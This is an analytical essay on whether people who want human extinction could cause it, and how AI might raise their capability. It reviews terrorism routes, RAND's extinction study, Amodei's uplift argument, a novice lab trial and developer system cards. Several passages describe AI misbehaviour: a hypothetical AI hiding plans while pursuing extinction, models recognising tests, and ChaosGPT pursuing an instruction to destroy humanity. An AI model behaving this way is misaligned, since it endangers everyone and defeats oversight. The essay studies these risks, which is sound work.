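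The most obvious route is an attack meant to cause a global catastrophe. They think engineered microorganisms are the only current weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and release by themselves on the necessary scale, because these can multiply and spread without further help. Traditional microbiology would probably not be enough, since diseases face natural limits and people would respond to an outbreak. Attackers would need genetic engineering to overcome these obstacles, and experts disagree about when that might become feasible.

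Terrorists could not plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, but they might provoke states into using theirs. They could break into the systems that control the weapons, feed false signals to an early-warning system, or stage an attack and plant evidence blaming a rival state. This would work only if leaders reacted as the terrorists hoped, probably during an existing crisis.

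Sabotaging protective measures, as in the example of an insider at NASA, takes less skill. The saboteur might not even want a catastrophe. For example, radical environmentalists could disrupt a project to cool the climate because they thought the project was harmful. The result depends heavily on timing. Leaders could reschedule a climate summit that terrorists had disrupted, but they could not postpone deflecting an asteroid that was about to hit.

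Terrorists might also cause systemic harm without intending it. Besides prompting the restrictions on research already described, a major attack could distract governments from other dangers or lead them to overreact. For example, a government might remove the safeguards from a very powerful AI system to hunt down a terrorist group.

| Route | Wish for catastrophe | Skill and resources | Dependence on circumstances |
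|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Essential | Extraordinary | Lower than for the other routes |
| Provoking states into war | Usually essential | High | High |
| Sabotaging protection | Sometimes essential | Often modest | Very high |
| Unintended systemic harm | None | Can be low | Very high |

The routes to catastrophe that take the least skill therefore depend most on luck. Kallenborn and Ackerman compare a crude assassination that happens to start a war between great powers with the detonation of a nuclear weapon, which is far harder to arrange but depends less on what happens next. In the N and p model, ordinary terrorism adds many more attempts that could cause systemic harm, but each has only a minute chance of ending in global catastrophe.

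They conclude that terrorism could theoretically cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation, but is extremely unlikely to do so in the near to medium term. In *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023), Ackerman says that there are definitely people who would like to destroy humanity, but that he would not lose sleep over it "at the moment". He considers sabotage much more plausible than a direct attack.

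Kallenborn and Ackerman don't quantify their conclusion, and they call their comparison of the routes preliminary. They also expect that AI and other technologies could lower the barriers considerably. But their reasoning is persuasive for groups like those known so far, since even Aum's biological weapons never worked.

### How hard it is to kill the last survivors

RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, gives another reason for doubt. It considers an AI system that tries to exterminate humanity, but much of the reasoning would apply to people with the same aim. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining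 nuclear war, disease and climate change.

They concluded that firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would still have to be found and infected. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, though a few hundred megatonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

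Vermeer's team therefore did not rule out extinction. They concluded that the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. A human sect could have the same aim, but its members would find it especially hard to keep operating after the collapse. They would have to track down the remaining communities, and unless they had protected themselves and planned to die last, the disease would be killing them too.

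The 800,000 survivors would be scattered. A city of a million people would have about 100 left, and many of them might not survive the loss of food, power and medicine. RAND's argument makes extinction look very difficult, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that a pathogen could end modern civilisation.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. It also argues that a conqueror only needs to kill enough people to make the rest submit. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01 per cent. Once an AI had control, it could exterminate people by any method and take as long as it liked.

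The reply identifies a real gap in RAND's analysis, though it leaves out the soldiers who died before the Dutch surrender. The gap matters much less for terrorists. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, whereas a small sect could frighten people but not govern them. The argument would apply better to an omnicidal movement that had taken over a powerful state, and no such movement has ever existed.

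### Thorstad's doubts about the numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the way people arrive at high estimates of the risk. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he criticises the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, Thorstad argues more broadly that people who make high estimates overestimate threats to humanity's future.

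Ord argues that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone with omnicidal tendencies could grow "thousands or millions of times larger". This growth in N is a reason the risk might rise, but it doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near 1 in 30. With the invented values used earlier, about 340,000 people would have to be able to make an attempt for the risk to reach that level. Ord's 1 in 30 estimate also covers states and accidents, so it is even weaker evidence of how common the wish is.

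Thorstad accepts that biotechnology could become more dangerous but wants much more evidence before he accepts such a high figure. He also says most experts think the existential risk from biology this century is low. Some readers replied that he had cited only a few groups of researchers, too few to show what most experts believe. Others argued that the failures of past weapons programmes are weak evidence of what people could do with the biology of 2085. But vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so we cannot assume that attackers will gain more than defenders.

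Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with anyone who gives a specific number, and neither Bostrom nor Sotos meets it. But the lack of evidence for a high estimate doesn't establish a low one. The academic literature may also underrepresent skeptics of these risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics of the idea that AI could cause extinction had mostly made their case in the media and on blogs, and had published very little rigorous academic work. The same seems partly true of biological risk, since Thorstad published his criticism of Ord on his blog.

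### Groups that want their own side to live

A movement with a particular enemy can still cause a global catastrophe, because a contagious disease may kill many more people than the movement intended. Bostrom thinks al-Qaeda, which wanted Muslims to survive, would probably have used the nuclear and biological weapons it was seeking.

People do not control where a contagious disease spreads. Sotos points to an influenza virus that had apparently been preserved in a laboratory and caused a pandemic in the late 1970s. Its descendants were still circulating about 30 years later. The pandemic appears to have been unintended, but it shows that a laboratory strain can spread worldwide.

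A group might hope to protect its own side with a vaccine. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a robotics company that is fighting a government, releases lethal pathogens and keeps the only vaccine for its employees. The company tries to bargain with the vaccine but fails, and most of humanity dies. A real group would have to develop the vaccine in secret, make sure it worked and give it to everyone it wanted to save. That might be possible for a sect of a few dozen people, but hardly for a movement that claims to fight for a nation or a worldwide faith. Such a movement has good reason to avoid contagious weapons, provided it understands how they spread.

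Even if most movements are careful, the exceptions could contribute as much to the risk as people who want everyone dead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who want everyone dead make one attempt a century and succeed once in a thousand attempts. Suppose also that enemy-defined groups try to start an epidemic ten times as often, that one attempt in a hundred works, and that one in a hundred of those epidemics becomes a global catastrophe. Each kind of attacker would then cause a catastrophe about once in 100,000 years. However, an epidemic that escaped from an enemy-defined group would be much more likely to leave survivors, because nobody would be trying to find and kill them.

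## How AI changes who could act on such a wish

The danger from people who want mass death depends on how many of them could cause it, and AI may increase that number. The best-known argument that it will comes from Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, makes the chatbot Claude. He published it in an essay on his personal blog on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

### Amodei's argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that few people have had both the motive and the ability to cause mass destruction, because the ability tends to come with a stable life. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill on that scale, but can do little more than attack a school.

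Amodei fears that AI will break this link. He expects chatbots to guide a person of average ability through a difficult project over weeks or months, as technical support staff help someone fix a computer. The loner would then have a virologist's ability but not the same reasons for restraint.

If he is right, the number of attempts would grow faster than the number of people able to make one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 specialists could start a deadly epidemic and that each has a one in 10 million chance of trying in any given year. We should expect one attempt every 1,000 years. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to 10 million other people, each with a one in a million chance of trying in any given year. We should expect ten attempts a year from them, 10,000 times as many. The larger number of people accounts for a factor of 1,000, and their greater willingness for a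 factor of ten.

Amodei accepts that some skilled people have wanted to kill. He names Ted Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins, the US government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. None of them used a contagious disease, and Amodei says this was because they couldn't make or obtain one. That is a fair account of Aum, whose biological programme failed repeatedly, but it is less convincing for the other two. Kaczynski chose particular victims for his bombs, and some of the anthrax letters advised the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible.

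Research on terrorists' education seems to count against Amodei. In CTC Sentinel, Peter Bergen describes a study he co-wrote of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and all the masterminds had degrees. Amodei replies that if an attack takes skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, even if most of those who want to attack are not. This reply applies to Bergen's sample because it included only people behind attacks that had taken place. But Bergen also cites a larger study of 335 terrorists with various ideologies, which found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had been to university. Engineering is very different from virology, but years of technical study clearly don't always stop people from wanting to kill.

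Amodei mostly fears attacks that would kill millions. His main example of something that could kill everyone is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In the worst case, he writes, these organisms could destroy all life on earth. Nobody has made one yet. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades, and Amodei thinks AI far more capable than today's might make them possible sooner.

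### Whether a loner would bother

Amodei says he has rarely seen anyone raise the best objection to his argument, which is that even if AI could help people carry out biological attacks, those it would help most might not want to. Such an attack would probably infect the attacker. It wouldn't appeal to someone with military-style fantasies, and it is hard to aim at particular people. It might also take months, and most disturbed people aren't that patient.

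He adds in a footnote that mass murderers copy each other. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, although no new technology explains the change. This supports the objection by suggesting that killers choose a method partly because others have used it. It also suggests that one notorious biological attack could inspire more.

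Amodei nevertheless considers the objection "very flimsy protection". He argues that a loner's motives can change for no reason, and that ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, are often willing to spend years on a plan. Even if the motive is extremely rare, it has to arise only once. He would bet that an attack won't happen immediately once it becomes widely possible, but over a few years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions.

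That last claim is too strong. Someone with the motive must also keep going, avoid arrest and succeed, and if most attempts fail, a single attempt is unlikely to be enough.

The objection also applies much better to some people than to others. Eric Harris and Pekka-Eric Auvinen, the school attackers who wrote about the death of mankind, wanted a spectacle, and a slow, anonymous epidemic would not have given them one. Guy Bartkus, who bombed the fertility clinic in Palm Springs, was willing to die and wanted no life to remain, so infecting himself and killing indiscriminately might not have deterred him, although he did write that death should preferably be peaceful. Aum had the patience to keep working on biological weapons for about five years. The people whose aims best suit an epidemic are therefore often unlike the impulsive loner in Amodei's example, and they have less need for the discipline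 that he thinks AI would replace.

### What critics say about the loner

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi argues that Amodei is too cautious. He accuses Amodei of caricaturing people who are more worried about AI, and of using bland terms such as "autonomy risks" when he means that AI systems might take over. On misuse, Zvi sums up the sceptical view as "People Don't Do Things". On this view, few people seriously try to cause mass death, and those who do are usually bad at it, or the world would already look very different.

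But he adds that the damage from such attacks follows a power law, with most attacks small and a few enormous. If competent attempts are rare, the first success could be a catastrophe, with no smaller disaster first to prompt better defences. This is a good reason not to judge the worst case by past attacks, but it isn't evidence of how often competent attempts will happen.

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni was answering other warnings, but he criticizes the same picture of a "disturbed, angry loner". He doubts that someone with only a high school education could make a dangerous agent, handle it safely, release it effectively and tell nobody. He grants that AI might help with parts of the work, but thinks obtaining the right strain and spreading it would remain big obstacles. He also asks why such a person wouldn't simply buy a rifle. Bergen's figures support him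 on this point. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

Mauroni also challenges his readers to name one existing terrorist group with such goals, and asks whether they are still fantasising about "apocalyptic death cults". Aum and RISE were both real, but no publicly known group today is trying to kill nearly everyone. This is only modestly reassuring, because RISE went from its founding to a plot against Chicago's water in about two months, and the police learned of it only when two recruits told them.

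Others doubt that novices are the main danger. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet the anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. This record fits Amodei's view that specialists rarely want to kill, but it is not evidence of how people without their training would behave with the same ability.

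Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, makes a similar point in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. She says AI amplifies the expertise of organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff, rather than replacing it. If that remains true, AI will make the few skilled people who want mass death more dangerous without greatly increasing their number.

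### Doing without accomplices

The need to find others who share the wish protects the world only while the work takes several people. Accomplices provide labour and skill, but each can refuse or go to the police, as RISE's two recruits did.

Amodei points out that dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. A dictatorship that could give the work to AI would not have this limit. Similarly, a sect or a single person who gave the planning, research and troubleshooting to software would have fewer people to persuade or deceive. Motives that could never hold a group together, such as a private delusion, would then matter as much as a shared doctrine.

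Groups also encourage their members, and a chatbot may do that too. Mother Jones (2026) reports broad evidence that long conversations with flattering chatbots can create strong feelings of intimacy and trust, including in troubled people. A chatbot might mostly agree with someone whose ideas would horrify his friends.

So far AI has replaced only part of an accomplice's work. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, found no public evidence that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen. Some companies let customers send experiments to robotic laboratories, but Transformer reports that complex biological work still involves too many steps to automate fully. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast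 AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* says attacks could become more common if automation improves or if economic upheaval leaves more people angry enough to consider one.

A company that runs a chatbot can see what people ask it, which gives it a new way to notice someone planning an attack. This helps only if somebody acts on it. Months before the February 2026 shootings at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the attacker's account but did not tell the police. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no record with a company.

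### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best test of whether AI gives untrained people a specialist's ability is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a laboratory study run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

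The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus, they attempted tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
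| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main result could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help more with individual parts of the work. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, though only the difference in growing cells among regular attenders was statistically significant. Its members also got further through almost every step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

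The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not improve results dramatically, but only weak evidence against a modest improvement.

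The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. Although they were paid by the hour, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. A loner with no pay and no timetable would presumably find it harder to persist, which gives Amodei's "best objection" some support.

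Bad advice may have been one reason for the poor results. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test, but novices often didn't know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot. The analysis also found that models from 2026 were more accurate.

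This weakens the common reassurance that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain only by doing the work. SecureBio scientists, including Mak, had already argued in October against relying on that reassurance. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. But nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models, so we don't know whether better advice helps more novices succeed.

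### What the developers say about their own models

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. In biology, they try to measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Their estimates have become more worrying. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under stricter protections because of what it could do in biology, but said it was "not sure" how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

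Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The range Hong and colleagues found for a typical laboratory task includes a doubling but not a tripling. The figures may not conflict, because most published studies of uplift have tested whether people can write a good plan, which is easier than carrying it out.

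Anthropic now judges help with known and new chemical or biological weapons separately. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons of kinds that already exist. CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

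A known weapon might be enough for a massacre, but an attacker who wanted to kill nearly everyone would probably need a new one.

All of these companies assess their own models, choosing the tests and deciding which results would be alarming. They earn money when they release a model, which gives them a reason to play down the danger, though they may also benefit from making their models sound powerful. Bergen finds warnings about AI and biological weapons more credible because they come from industry leaders rather than politicians, but those leaders sell the technology, so their warnings still need independent evidence.

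Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their answers may not reflect how they would behave otherwise. None of the tests measures how many people want to cause mass death, and Anthropic says it has a limited understanding of who might attack, partly because governments keep that information secret.

An outside group, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, questioned 27 models about weapons of mass destruction, according to Bergen. It found that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and that a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack with one. This test avoids the conflict of interest, but it measures the models' answers, not what anyone could do with them. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that technical barriers currently make it very unlikely that one person or a tiny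 group could engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. It proposes specific abilities for developers to watch for as signs that those barriers are falling.

### What attackers have asked chatbots for

Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, is the clearest known case of someone who wanted all life to end and also used a chatbot. In a court filing against Daniel Park, the man accused of supplying him, the FBI said that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. The bomb he asked about was meant for one building.

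Other attackers had narrower aims. Police in Las Vegas said that Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on New Year's Day 2025, had used ChatGPT to research explosives. He killed himself, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher whose work Bergen describes, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. She found that it had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that Islamic State members had trained the group in person. Neither case involved weapons of mass destruction.

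A case in India came closer to biological weapons. Digi24 reports that in 2025 police investigated a doctor and others who had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to make ricin, a poison from castor beans. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. Bergen, describing what seems to be the same case, says the doctor had links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch and never used the poison. Like other toxins, ricin could not have caused an epidemic.

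Some cases involve encouragement more than technical help. In a Mother Jones article on mass shootings, including those at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University, several specialists in threat assessment, who try to identify people likely to become violent, warned that chatbots can speed up violent thinking and planning. One said that getting technical information for a plan also gives people "a feeling of power". The article also describes what appears to be the first lawsuit to claim that ChatGPT encouraged a murder, in which a disturbed man killed his 83-year-old mother. These specialists see the most alarming cases, and many of the attackers might have become violent without a chatbot.

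The most skilled users publicly known are scientists. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic that September, in which researchers used Claude for worrying biological work until the company blocked them. In one, according to Digi24, they were planning to alter a dangerous bird flu virus so that it could spread more easily among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Some of the researchers kept trying after Claude refused, which is suspicious but does not reveal what they wanted. The bird flu case is the only one of the five that involved a potential pandemic, and there is no public evidence that anyone in it wanted to start one.

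None of the other attackers is known to have sought help with killing on a larger scale than a local attack. But the public learns about such requests only when an attack, an arrest or a company's report reveals them.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity. The agent, ChaosGPT, ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out by itself. The user also told ChaosGPT to establish global dominance, cause chaos, control humanity through manipulation and attain immortality.

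ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It tried to enlist another AI model, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter. Twitter soon suspended its account, and ChaosGPT harmed nobody.

The user behind ChaosGPT probably did not want everyone dead. The agent's goals contradict each other, since nobody can control humanity after destroying it, and the user published videos of the agent at work, which suggests a wish to entertain or provoke. In this respect ChaosGPT resembles the notice in the *Earth First! Journal* that requested a virus to kill every human.

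But a notice does nothing unless a reader acts on it, whereas the agent began working on its goals without needing anyone else to share them. It failed because it had no access to weapons and was not very capable. If someone gave the same instructions to a much more capable agent, it would matter far less whether the person was joking, and safety would depend mainly on whether the agent refused and what it could access.
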